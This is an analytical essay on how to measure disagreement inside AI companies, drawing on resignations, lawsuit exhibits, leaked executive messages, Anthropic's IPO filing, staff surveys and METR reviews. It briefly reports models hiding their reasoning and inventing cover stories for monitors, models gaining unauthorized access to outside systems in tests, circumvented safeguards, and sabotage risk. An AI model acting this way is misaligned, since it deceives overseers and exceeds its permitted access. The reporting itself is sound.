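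How far the share of dissenters drops depends on who leaves. If nine of the 15 people who leave are dissenters, 21 dissenters remain among 85 staff, or about 25 percent. If dissenters are no more likely to leave than anyone else, the share stays at about 30 percent.

Hiring can affect the level of internal disagreement more than resignations do at companies that grow as fast as these. Suppose the organization with 85 staff, 15 of them dissenters, hires 170 people who have read its published position, and 17 of the new staff disagree with it. The number of dissenters rises from 15 to 32, but their share of the staff falls from 17.6 to 12.5 percent. It would then be accurate to say either that dissent has grown or that the company is more united.

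Ordinary turnover gives some idea of how unusual a public resignation is. SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers through online profiles, estimated in 2025 that Anthropic kept about 80 percent of its hires for two years and OpenAI about 67 percent. If people leave at a steady rate, roughly 11 percent would leave Anthropic each year and 18 percent would leave OpenAI. Based on LinkedIn headcounts from July 2026, that would be about 590 departures a year from Anthropic and 1,900 from OpenAI. The true numbers could be quite different, since both companies have grown a lot since SignalFire's estimate and many of their staff are new.

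Lichtenberg counted Coxon's resignation as at least the fifth notable exit or mass statement over safety from the leading laboratories since 2023. That count leaves out Adler and several others, but even 50 such exits would be a very small share of all departures. Most of the other people who left presumably did so for ordinary reasons, such as a better offer, a new company or exhaustion. An unknown number will have left because they disagreed with their employer but never said so.

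Safety staff at OpenAI seem to have left unusually fast in 2024. Kokotajlo told *Fortune* that August that about 30 people there had been working on AGI safety and only about 16 remained. He said those who left had given up individually rather than in an organized protest. His figures are one former employee's recollection of a small group, and the departures include people OpenAI had fired. But losing nearly half of a team within months is well above the normal turnover of a third of new hires in two years. Only a few of those who left published reasons as specific as Leike's.

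People who publicly explain their resignations are not a fair sample of those who leave. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements discouraged any criticism. Public statements also take work. Coxon evidently prepared his with reporters, since according to paddo, the *Wall Street Journal* published an exclusive article quoting him 18 minutes before his posts appeared. Someone who leaves because they think the company is too frightened of its own technology has less reason to make that effort, since a newspaper is unlikely to want the story. Published resignations therefore probably make the staff of AI companies look more alarmed than they are, just as official posts probably make them look more contented.

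Money affects when staff resign. Axios notes that earlier researchers who resigned over safety had worked at their companies for years and had presumably collected their shares. Someone who loses confidence in leadership in March may wait for a vesting date or share sale in October, and reporters will then look for the cause in what the company did in September.

Staff who resign also take their views to other companies. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks of leaving OpenAI, and Coxon made the same move two years later. Each move makes OpenAI's remaining staff a little less worried on average and Anthropic's a little more so, which may partly explain why senior people at Anthropic agreed with Coxon so readily. When Coxon left Anthropic, he said he was leaving the industry altogether, so his departure did not bring his views to another laboratory.

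## Court exhibits, leaked messages and investor filings

Coxon said that AI executives sound calmer in the press than they do in private. Outsiders can rarely test such claims, but lawsuits and leaks sometimes expose what leaders wrote when they didn't expect the public to read it. A share sale can also reveal risks that a company might otherwise not have mentioned, because securities law requires the company to disclose them.

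### What OpenAI's founders promised and what they wrote down

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI, gave it tens of millions of dollars and left its board in February 2018. He sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, had broken a promise to keep it a nonprofit. Musk's lawyers got access to Brockman's private journal through the lawsuit, and both sides published old emails they thought helped their case. Some of this material was written within weeks of statements the founders made to the public or to Musk.

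| When | Said to the public or to a donor | Written privately |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2015 | Backers have committed $1 billion | Musk: a figure of $100 million would sound "hopeless" beside Google's and Facebook's spending |
| December 2015 to January 2016 | OpenAI will strongly encourage its researchers to publish | Sutskever: it will make sense to be less open as AI gets closer |
| September to November 2017 | Altman is "enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure," and Brockman would like to continue with it | Brockman: "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit" |
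| Early 2018 | Musk is leaving the board to avoid a conflict with Tesla's work on AI | Musk: OpenAI is "on a path of certain failure relative to Google" |

Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million before Musk urged them to announce $1 billion. Fortune (2024), citing OpenAI's own account, reports that Musk eventually gave the nonprofit under $45 million and that other donors together gave over $90 million. Musk had offered to cover whatever other donors didn't provide, so the founders may have believed the announcement when they made it. Still, it overstated the money OpenAI's nonprofit would raise by a factor of about seven.

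Three weeks after OpenAI's launch, Sutskever emailed the other founders that "it's totally OK to not share the science" once AI was close, although he thought sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being, partly because it helped with recruiting. Musk replied "Yup." This private view differed from OpenAI's public text, but the founders who wrote about it agreed with each other. A gap between what an organization publishes and what its leaders think is therefore not, by itself, a sign of internal disagreement.

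The 2017 exchange was at the center of the lawsuit. By that September, the founders doubted that a nonprofit could raise enough money. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) reprints notes of a call in which Musk himself talks about moving to something "essentially philanthropic" that would be a B-corp or C-corp (a for-profit company with or without a stated public purpose). The founders then fell out over who would control the for-profit. In a joint email, Sutskever and Brockman told Musk they feared he would end up with absolute power over AGI, and told Altman they didn't understand why he wanted so badly to be chief executive.

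According to Fortune (2025), Musk answered that this was "the final straw" and that he would stop paying until the others firmly committed to staying. Altman replied that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit. Shivon Zilis, who carried messages between Musk and the others, told Musk that Brockman wanted to continue with the nonprofit too. On November 6, after breakfast with Sutskever, Brockman wrote in his journal that "we truly want the b-corp." Further on, he wrote that they could not claim to be committed to the nonprofit, because if they converted it three months later "then it was a lie."

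### Two readings of a journal

OpenAI asked Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers to throw the case out before trial, and she refused in January 2026. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026), she compared Zilis's September assurance with the November note. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a website that follows AI lawsuits, quotes her as writing that the notes "could be read to suggest that Brockman intended to deceive." At this stage a judge decides only whether a reasonable jury could side with the person suing, and must read any ambiguous passage in that person's favor, so she did not find that Brockman intended to deceive.

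OpenAI says Musk's lawyers cut the quotations to suit their case. At the time, Musk was asking Brockman and Sutskever to commit to the nonprofit by giving him two more board seats and promising not to quit for a while. According to OpenAI, Brockman thought it would be dishonest to accept those terms and convert the organization later, so he and Sutskever never accepted them. The company adds that Musk and his staff knew the two men preferred a for-profit structure.

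This fits the passage about a lie, which reads naturally as a man deciding not to make a promise he might break. It also fits the line that it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit from him," which Musk's side quoted as an admission, since people don't usually describe their own plans that way. It fits less well with Brockman's statement that "the true answer is that we want him out," or with OpenAI's concession that the founders privately considered removing Musk from the board. The extracts don't show whether Altman and Brockman meant their assurances in September and changed their minds within seven weeks, or were telling a donor what he wanted to hear.

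The same entry also shows how hard it is to find a consensus even among three people. Altman called his own views weak and said he mainly wanted the other two to be happy. Sutskever described his preferences as "not set in stone" before the breakfast where, according to Brockman, the two of them truly wanted the for-profit. Brockman wanted Musk out, but recorded that Sutskever felt they "morally should not be kicking elon out." Someone who read only one of these lines would form a confident but mistaken idea of what OpenAI's leaders thought that day. The published extracts don't record the opinions of the researchers who worked for them.

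People also use journals to try out thoughts they later drop. Brockman ended up ranking a for-profit with suitable controls first, a well-funded nonprofit second, and quitting to start something else third. In ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Juicy details from Greg Brockman’s deposition* (2026), he concedes that becoming a billionaire was a secondary motive and that "it definitely mattered" to him. When OpenAI announced itself in 2015, it said it was free of any need to generate a financial return. That doesn't contradict Brockman's account, since an organization with no duty to make money can employ people who want to make some, but a donor might have wanted to know about his motive.

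OpenAI's February 2018 announcement of Musk's departure was about as uninformative as its later one about Dario Amodei. It said that Tesla was doing more AI work and that Musk would continue to donate and advise. The Tesla explanation was partly true, because Musk did intend to pursue AGI there. But the announcement gave no indication that the other founders had refused him control, or that he expected OpenAI to fail.

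At the trial, which began in late April 2026, Brockman testified that he had never committed to Musk to keep OpenAI a nonprofit (Yuan (2026), *Personal diary of OpenAI’s Brockman revealed to US jury in Musk lawsuit*). On May 18, after three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors took two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but the judge immediately adopted it and dismissed the claims as untimely (Goldman (2026), *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). Neither the jury nor the judge ruled on whether the founders had misled Musk, so the verdict doesn't support either side's reading of the journal. The court came closest to addressing the merits in 2025, when Gonzalez Rogers called the question of whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust at all "a toss-up" (quoted in Law360, *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From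 Turning Into For-Profit Entity*).

### The removal of Sam Altman

Musk argued that OpenAI's board had noticed the same dishonesty when it fired Altman in November 2023, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). His lawyers therefore questioned people who took part in the firing, and their testimony can be compared with the board's public statements at the time.

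On Friday, November 17, the board announced that after "a deliberative review process" it had concluded that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board." The board said it no longer had confidence in him and that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, would take over temporarily. The announcement gave no example of a lack of candor.

Sutskever, who voted to remove Altman, testified in October 2025 that he had written a 52-page memo at the request of the three independent directors. It began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Most of the evidence in it, including the screenshots, came from Murati. Sutskever sent the memo as a self-deleting message because he was afraid it would leak. He had been thinking about Altman's removal for at least a year and had waited until the board no longer had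 a majority friendly to Altman.

The announcement accurately stated the main complaint, which was that directors didn't trust Altman. It didn't indicate that Sutskever, the chief scientist, had prepared the case, or that the executive it promoted had supplied much of the material. Its word "deliberative" is also hard to reconcile with Sutskever's testimony that the process was rushed, which he attributed to the board's inexperience. Directors may have said so little to protect their sources, and a detailed public accusation could have brought a lawsuit.

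Many outsiders assumed that the board had split from Altman over the dangers of AI. The day after his removal, however, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told staff in a memo that the decision had nothing to do with safety, finances or security and came from a breakdown in communication. A law firm's review, which OpenAI summarized in March 2024 but didn't publish, similarly attributed the removal to a loss of trust and found that Altman's conduct had not required it. Toner has given a different account, saying that the board learned about ChatGPT's release from Twitter and that Altman more than once gave directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

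These accounts conflict less than they seem to. A director can lose trust in a chief executive because of what he said about safety checks without objecting to the company's pace. In the terms used for the imaginary laboratory, this was mostly a disagreement about whether to trust the leader, though much of the public discussed it as a disagreement about risk.

Sutskever's testimony also has weaknesses. He was recalling events from two years earlier, after publicly regretting his part in them, and he admitted that he hadn't checked Murati's stories with the other people involved. He said he had since learned how much firsthand knowledge matters. He also testified that during the weekend after the firing, the board discussed merging with Anthropic and putting its leaders in charge. He said he was unhappy about the idea and that Toner was the most supportive. Toner, who had voted the same way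 as Sutskever that Friday, disputes parts of this account, and the two disagree about what their colleagues wanted the next day.

In his most revealing answer, Sutskever said he had not expected employees to cheer Altman's firing, but had not expected them to feel strongly either way. Three days later, nearly all of them, including Murati, had signed the letter demanding Altman's return. Whatever mixture of loyalty, money and pressure led them to sign, Sutskever had badly misjudged their reaction, despite being a co-founder who had worked with them for eight years. Outsiders reading OpenAI's announcements had much less information than he did.

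### Messages that chief executives write to their staff

In leaked messages to employees, executives tend to be blunter than they are in public but more guarded than they would be in a private journal. They are trying to persuade a few thousand people and know that any of them could pass the text to a reporter.

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei argued that a coalition of democracies should secure the lead in powerful AI. In July 2025 *WIRED* published a message in which he told Anthropic's staff that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He acknowledged that the money would probably enrich dictators, and wrote that he wasn't thrilled about it. But he said that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on, and that staying at the frontier would be much harder without Gulf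 capital. He still thought building large data centers in the region was dangerous, but he distinguished that from a purely financial stake. That September, Qatar's sovereign wealth fund took part in Anthropic's next funding round.

The message doesn't show that Amodei's essay was insincere, since someone can want democracies to lead and also think that his company needs the money. Amodei told staff which downsides he was willing to accept, but the public didn't learn this until the leak. He also warned staff that outsiders would accuse the company of hypocrisy, and the care he took over the argument suggests that he expected objections from inside as well. The leak itself shows only that at least one person there thought the public should see the message, and that person may have agreed with the decision and disliked only the secrecy.

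The second message came out of the dispute with the Pentagon. In late February 2026, within hours of OpenAI announcing its own military contract, Amodei wrote to staff that OpenAI's public account of the deal was "straight up lies" and its safeguards largely "safety theater." He claimed that OpenAI had accepted the terms because it cared about placating its employees, while Anthropic cared about preventing abuses. *The Information* published the message in early March, and Amodei apologized for its tone the next day. He said it did not reflect his "careful or considered views" and wrote publicly that Anthropic had much more in common with the Pentagon than differences.

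The angry private message may not reflect its writer's settled view any better than the later apology does. The apology is weak evidence of a change of heart, because it came while the company was trying to repair relations with the government. But people also write things on a terrible day that they wouldn't defend a week later, and privacy doesn't make a hasty judgment more accurate. The charge about placating employees is a guess by a competitor who had no access to OpenAI's deliberations and was recruiting from the same small group of researchers. It does at least show that one chief executive thought another had shaped a public position with staff opinion in mind.

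By then the press had published a long internal message of Amodei's, so he had the same reason as Federal Reserve officials after 1993 to keep frank remarks off the record. Later leaked messages from Anthropic may therefore be less candid than earlier ones.

### How many is "many"?

Mills (2026) reported in *AI employees sound alarm*, published by Axios on November 24, that "many employees" at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. She cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates. The sources said that researchers had not found a way to control these models, and that the most advanced ones had shown signs of hiding their reasoning or inventing a cover story for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff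 were also arguing about whether to keep future models for internal use only.

Two dozen sources is a lot for a story of this kind, so Mills was probably not relaying one person's grievance. She also found sources at two rival companies, who had little reason to coordinate. Neither company denied what she wrote. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," that the hardest safety work was still ahead, and that the company might hold back even when it was costly. The spokesperson also mentioned delays to the pretraining of a recent model.

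The number of sources doesn't show how many employees hold the view, though. If 25 people had spoken to Mills and all had worked at the two companies, they would have been about 0.16 percent of the roughly 16,000 people who listed those employers on LinkedIn in July, but some of the people she quotes on the debate were outside the companies. The sources were describing their colleagues' views as well as their own. They may all have had the same few dozen colleagues in mind, and "many" could describe 60 people or 6,000.

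An honest source can also overestimate how many staff disagree. Suppose 40 of the imaginary laboratory's 400 staff work on safety, and 30 of them and 36 of the other 360 think a new model is too dangerous to release. That is 66 people, or 16.5 percent of the staff. A reporter who knows 12 people on the safety team will probably hear from about nine that the model is unsafe, and each of the nine can truthfully add that most of the people they work with agree. If the reporter has no contacts in sales or product engineering, the resulting story could describe widespread opposition within the company.

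Readers can't correct for any of this when sources are anonymous, because they don't know which teams the sources belong to, how senior they are or whether they are about to leave. An anonymous source also gives up much less than Coxon did by resigning, so speaking anonymously is a weaker sign of conviction, although an employee caught talking to a reporter could lose their job. But anonymity lets reporters hear from people who would never sign a letter. The firings at OpenAI a few weeks earlier had given its staff good reason to talk only anonymously.

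The wording also leaves the employees' position unclear. According to the headline, they think the models are too powerful "to ever release," but in the article they no longer believe the models can be safely released, which might mean never or not until the safeguards improve. An engineer who thinks the model needs six more months of work and one who thinks nobody should have trained it could both have answered yes to the reporter's question.

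The view is also closer to the official position than the word "scoop" suggests. Mills quotes Hubinger writing publicly in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe," and Altman praising his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits. Her report differs from public statements mainly in two complaints about the leaders. Several employees said that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and those who knew most about the models feared that executives would put profit first. The leaders' own essays would be very unlikely to include such complaints.

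### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic was not entirely free to choose what it said in its investor filing of October 26, 2026, even though the filing was not a leak. In September, the news site The State of AI had pointed out that talk of extinction had been "unusually cheap" for Anthropic because it set the company apart from its competitors, and that a document signed by its officers would be different.

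American law makes such documents long. Investors can sue if the registration statement contains a falsehood or leaves out a fact needed to keep it from being misleading, and they don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anybody. Directors and the banks selling the shares are also liable unless they can show that they investigated properly. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counted 69,800 words of risk factors in Anthropic's filing, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. The Securities and Exchange Commission asks companies for an extra summary if the risk section runs past 15 pages, and Anthropic's section is about six times that length.

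The same liability makes the wording defensive. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes in full the sentence on extinction, which begins "Concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers." The concerns are that sufficiently advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if people developed and ran it without appropriate safeguards. Anthropic doesn't say that it shares these concerns, and it gives no probability.

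Elsewhere, Anthropic's leaders have expressed much more concern than an investor would guess from the sentence in the prospectus. Amodei opened his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* by warning that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and that it was unclear whether it had the maturity to use it. He and Hubinger have both put the chance of disaster at 10 percent or more.

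Mowshowitz complained that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treats alignment as an ordinary engineering problem and plays the danger down "quite a lot." Mills, who compared the filing with those of other companies, thought it unusually candid, whereas Mowshowitz compared it with what Anthropic's own people say. His criticism also applies more to what the filing says about extinction than to the rest of the section. In a passage that Nolan quotes, Anthropic writes in its own voice that its ability to measure its models' alignment "may decline." It also concedes that models' capabilities may advance faster than its safety measures, and reports that four of its models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during tests.

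Fear of lawsuits also explains some odd phrasing. Courts have let investors sue companies for describing a problem as only possible when it had already happened, so Anthropic writes that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented." In a blog post, a communications team would probably have cut the admission that the safeguards have already been circumvented.

The filing is a poor guide to how Anthropic ranks these dangers, because its purpose is to tell investors how they could lose money, whether through a catastrophe or a canceled contract. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, notes that the company lists its own stance on safety as a risk because it could bring "disproportionate regulatory action." The filing thus warns investors both that Anthropic's technology might do terrible harm and that voicing concern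 about this in public might hurt the share price. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing offers little to the rest of the public and wants AI companies to publish a second prospectus for them. That is a fair complaint about the form.

In the passages that Nolan, Mills and ABC News quote, the phrase "within our organization" comes closest to disclosing staff dissent. It confirms that some people at Anthropic worry about extinction, which was already known. It doesn't indicate how many do or whether their colleagues think they exaggerate. Their worry is also about AI in general, so they could hold it and still support everything the company does.

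Securities law would not normally require a company to disclose every internal disagreement with an opinion it states. In *Omnicare*, a 2015 case about opinions in registration statements, the Supreme Court imagined a company that says it believes a practice is legal after six senior lawyers have approved it and one junior lawyer has expressed doubts. The Court wrote that omitting those doubts would not make the statement misleading, even if the junior lawyer later turned out to be right, because reasonable investors know that opinions rest on a weighing of competing views. But the statement could be misleading if the company published it against its own lawyers' advice. By the same reasoning, Anthropic could probably tell investors that it believes its approach is responsible without mentioning a few researchers who disagree. The omission would be much harder to defend if most of its safety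 staff had told the board the opposite.

Disagreement would be a different matter if it threatened the business, for example if it were likely to drive away researchers the company couldn't replace. A month after the filing, Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, described tension between people drawn to the company by effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long worried about AI, and others looking forward to the share sale. Lawyers would have to decide whether a quarrel like that was serious enough to matter to a shareholder. The number of employees on each side would be relevant only if it affected the company's finances.

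## Staff surveys and disagreement recorded in official safety documents

Anthropic's prospectus mentions people inside the company who worry about extinction, but not how many there are. A survey could count them and, unlike an open letter, also count the people who disagree. Outside researchers have surveyed people at AI companies a few times, and Anthropic has polled small groups of its own staff about what its models can do. But nobody seems to have published a survey asking employees whether they agreed with a position their company had taken, so the existing results are only indirect evidence of internal consensus.

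### How likely people thought a catastrophe was

*“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (Bensinger, 2021) describes a May 2021 survey of about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI. Its two questions were how likely the future is to be drastically worse than it could have been (1) because humanity does too little technical safety research, and (2) because AI systems don't do what the people deploying them intended. Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sent the survey to MIRI's researchers and to people who had recently left OpenAI. Contacts at OpenAI, DeepMind and three other organizations passed it on to colleagues.

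Forty-four people responded, about 38 percent of those surveyed. The median probabilities they gave were 20 percent for the question about too little research and 30 percent for the one about AI systems not doing what people intended. One person put both probabilities at about 2 percent, and another put both above 95 percent.

The results are weak evidence about any one company. Only 27 respondents named an employer; five of them named MIRI, and none named DeepMind. Bensinger also warned that people's views may have affected whether they replied. For example, suppose 58 of the 117 people were seriously worried, and half of them replied but only a quarter of the others did. That would produce about 44 replies, the number Bensinger got, with 66 percent from worried people. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* raises the same problem with two larger surveys of AI experts from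 the 2010s, since people who thought the subject was stupid may not have bothered to reply.

In 2017 Bensinger predicted that at least 80 percent of the safety researchers at five organizations, including OpenAI and DeepMind, would put the chance of a permanent and drastic loss from unsolved safety problems above 10 percent. In the survey, 11 of the 19 researchers (58 percent) who named one of those organizations did so. Bensinger thinks opinion had partly shifted in the meantime but concedes that his prediction now looks doubtful. Like Sutskever in 2023, he may have misjudged people he knew well.

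In *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021) asked researchers to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to estimate how likely each of five scenarios was to have been the cause. The scenarios were a takeover by a single hostile system, a collapse caused by many influence-seeking systems, a gradual loss of control to systems with easily measured but wrong goals, a war that AI had made worse, and deliberate misuse. Of the 135 people contacted in August 2020, 75 replied.

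The median estimate for each of the five scenarios was between 10 and 12.5 percent, with 20 percent for anything else. Although the five medians were similar, individual researchers' estimates varied widely. 64 percent of the researchers gave at least three scenarios a chance of 10 percent or less, and every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70 percent or more. Most were also unsure of their answers, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

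Clarke and colleagues name twelve organizations, none of them a large AI company, so the survey is mainly evidence about nonprofits and universities. But it does show that people who agree AI is dangerous can disagree widely about what kind of disaster to expect.

### What people thought companies should do

A later survey, *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), reached more company staff. It invited 92 experts to rate how strongly they agreed with 50 statements about what AI developers should do. Fifty-one replied, including 25 who worked at AI developers (the survey's examples were OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta). For the average statement, 85 percent of respondents agreed and fewer than 5 percent disagreed.

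| Average rating | AI company staff | Academia | Nonprofits and think tanks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 50 statements | 1.54 | 1.16 | 1.36 |
| Let rival laboratories scrutinize the company's models | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Give independent researchers access to released models | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Notify the people a powerful model will affect | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Notify a government body before releasing a powerful model | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

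Company staff agreed with the list more than outsiders did overall, but they were less supportive of notifying governments. They were also less supportive of pausing development after discovering a dangerous capability, rating it 1.4 compared with 1.9 for everyone else. None of the differences on single statements was statistically significant. The overall difference was significant, but Schuett and colleagues tested it using 2,285 individual ratings from 51 people. Ratings by the same person aren't independent, so the result is less certain than it looks.

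The researchers acknowledge that vague wording partly explains the high agreement. Ninety-eight percent agreed that developers should assess a model's risks before release, but, as with a coalition text, two people can both agree with that and then argue about whether a particular assessment was good enough. Respondents as a whole also supported having a chief risk officer and a board risk committee, though the researchers found no public sign that any of the companies had either. That doesn't make the company staff dissenters, since a person can endorse a good practice without resenting an employer that hasn't adopted it.

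Schuett and colleagues chose people with a record in safety and governance, most of whom they already knew of. The answers from the 25 company employees are therefore a poor guide to what engineers or sales staff thought, even in 2023.

### The whistleblower group's survey

All three surveys are old, and the companies have since grown and changed. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a newer survey, but of AI experts in general, not the staff of particular companies.

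In 2026 the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) invited any employee of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, xAI or Microsoft's AI division to take an anonymous survey. AIWI asks what concerns staff might raise, what stops them and how their employers evaluate concerns. It promised a report but doesn't seem to have published one by early December.

AIWI has an interest in the result, because evidence that many employees are afraid to speak would strengthen its case. According to The Information, it was set up in Berlin to research and advocate for whistleblower protections, and it plans to use the findings to guide its own work. Coventry University helped develop the survey and the university's ethics board approved it, which is some reassurance, but ethics boards mostly protect participants and don't endorse a study's conclusions.

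AIWI promises not to compare or rank companies in its survey. This may encourage people to reply, but readers probably won't be able to tell whether fear is worse at OpenAI than at Google. To keep out impostors, AIWI plans to include questions that only an insider should be able to answer and to monitor "metadata on survey completion" for signs of bad faith. That monitoring is hard to reconcile with its promise, earlier on the same page, to collect no metadata.

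### Anthropic's polls of its own researchers

Until Anthropic rewrote its safety framework in February 2026, the framework required extra precautions for any model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Models were getting so good at the company's tests that the results no longer settled whether a model had reached that threshold. Anthropic therefore began asking staff who used the models every day, and relied increasingly on their opinions.

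| Model | Staff asked | First answers on replacing an entry-level researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 7 | None thought it could |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 18 | None thought it could, though two called it nearly a replacement |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 16 | 2 thought it already could, 3 thought it likely within three months, 11 thought it unlikely |
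| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 18 | 1 thought it already could, 4 saw a 50 percent chance within three months |

The 2025 surveys concentrated on the models' heaviest users. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic (2026) included people from general research and infrastructure, because the heaviest users may have jobs that are unusually easy to automate. Anthropic asked whether there was a more than 50 percent chance that better tools could make the model a "drop-in replacement" within three months.

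Five of the 16 people answered that this was likely or had already happened. Some of the five had given other answers inconsistent with this, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and concluded that each had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. In the same system card, it reported the result as "0 of 16" and used it as the main reason for deciding that the model was below the threshold.

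### What METR found wrong with "0 of 16"

METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report that relied on this survey, and had access to the questions. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) states that one of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic had told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different." METR thought it more accurate to report that 15 people put the chance below 50 percent after follow-up and one gave no direct answer.

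The missing answer matters less than the options on the form, the lowest of which was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)." Anthropic would have reported "0 of 16" whether all sixteen people put the chance at 45 percent or at 1 percent. METR recommended adding an option for a chance below 1 percent, or letting people write in any number.

METR also thought the form might lead people toward low answers. The form's title mentioned the stricter safety level, and staff were told at the start that their answers were a main input in deciding whether that level applied. The most important question was in a table about capabilities "we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

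The follow-up had a similar problem because Anthropic questioned only the people whose answers implied more risk. Some of the 11 who chose "unlikely" may also have misread the question, so the follow-up could lower the number of higher-risk answers but not raise it. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the five hard, though it saw only summaries of the conversations.

Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the original split, because outsiders couldn't have asked these questions without it. It also described its case as "more tenuous than for any previous model" and prepared the kind of safety report that crossing the threshold would have required, so the precautions didn't depend entirely on the survey. Still, METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have rejected the Risk Report's conclusion if it had only the evidence in the original report. It agreed that the risk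 was very low because of other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field of research.

A sample of 16 people would be inconclusive even if the question had been perfect. If 17 percent of the technical staff thought the model could replace a junior colleague, a random sample of that size would still include none of them about one time in twenty. The first answers, 5 out of 16, are consistent with a true share anywhere from roughly 11 to 59 percent, and that range assumes a random sample, which this was not.

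### The next model, without a follow-up

Two months later, the staff split in almost the same way over Mythos Preview, with 5 of 18 giving the higher answers. This time Anthropic reported the numbers without following up with any respondents. It wrote that it suspected the numbers would fall after a clarifying conversation, as they had before.

The answers mattered less under the new framework, which set the threshold at a model that could replace the company's entire research staff or roughly double the pace of AI progress. Someone could think Mythos Preview matched a junior engineer without thinking it was close to that threshold. The official finding depended mainly on the judgment of the Responsible Scaling Officer, who had talked to employees and watched how they worked. Anthropic conceded that it was "inherently difficult" to make the basis for this judgment clear to outsiders. Readers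 can see how 18 people answered, but not how much weight the officer gave their answers or what other employees told the officer.

In a separate survey for the same system card, technical staff estimated on average that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic wrote that it took this figure seriously and that the figure matched its own experience. But it estimated that overall progress had sped up less than twofold, partly because research also needs computing power. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks to what extent the fourfold figure is Anthropic's view as an institution.

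The gap had been wider in February, when the median respondent to the Opus 4.6 survey reported a 100 percent boost in productivity and Amodei estimated on a podcast that coding models gave a total speed-up of perhaps 15 to 20 percent. The respondents were describing their own work and Amodei seems to have been describing progress as a whole, so they may not have disagreed. But a journalist could quote either number as Anthropic's view.

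By June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 no longer had a section for a staff survey, though it had one for the model's opinion of Anthropic's alignment tests, headed "Claude's review of this assessment." Its summary puts the model "well below" the company's human engineers, and other sections cover the model's mistakes and how staff use it. According to Mowshowitz, the company's August 2026 Risk Report gave scores for a test of how well models could substitute for its researchers, with an unreleased model scoring 62.8 percent, up from 54.8 for Mythos Preview. A test may well measure the model better than a poll of 18 staff, but it doesn't show whether those staff agree with the company.

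### Reviews by colleagues and outsiders

A company can also let people who disagree with its conclusions publish their objections. Anthropic did this in October 2025 with a trial report on sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. The company argued that the risk from its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models was very low but not negligible. It released the report with a review by its own staff and another by METR.

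METR based its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) on drafts with and without Anthropic's redactions. Some of METR's reservations were about the method. It had to assume that Anthropic was answering many questions in good faith, and it warned that the same process wouldn't work with a developer that tried to game it. It also expected the techniques in Anthropic's report to become insufficient once AI systems could subvert tests.

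Anthropic wrote another sabotage risk report, for Opus 4.6, in February 2026. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR found the evidence generally clear but thought some places needed more analysis. Anthropic staff wrote internal reviews of this report and of the February Risk Report. METR received both, the first in draft, and lists them among the nonpublic evidence. Outsiders could read what Anthropic's internal reviewers thought of its argument in 2025, but a few months later they could learn from METR only that such reviews existed, not whether the reviewers had objected to anything.

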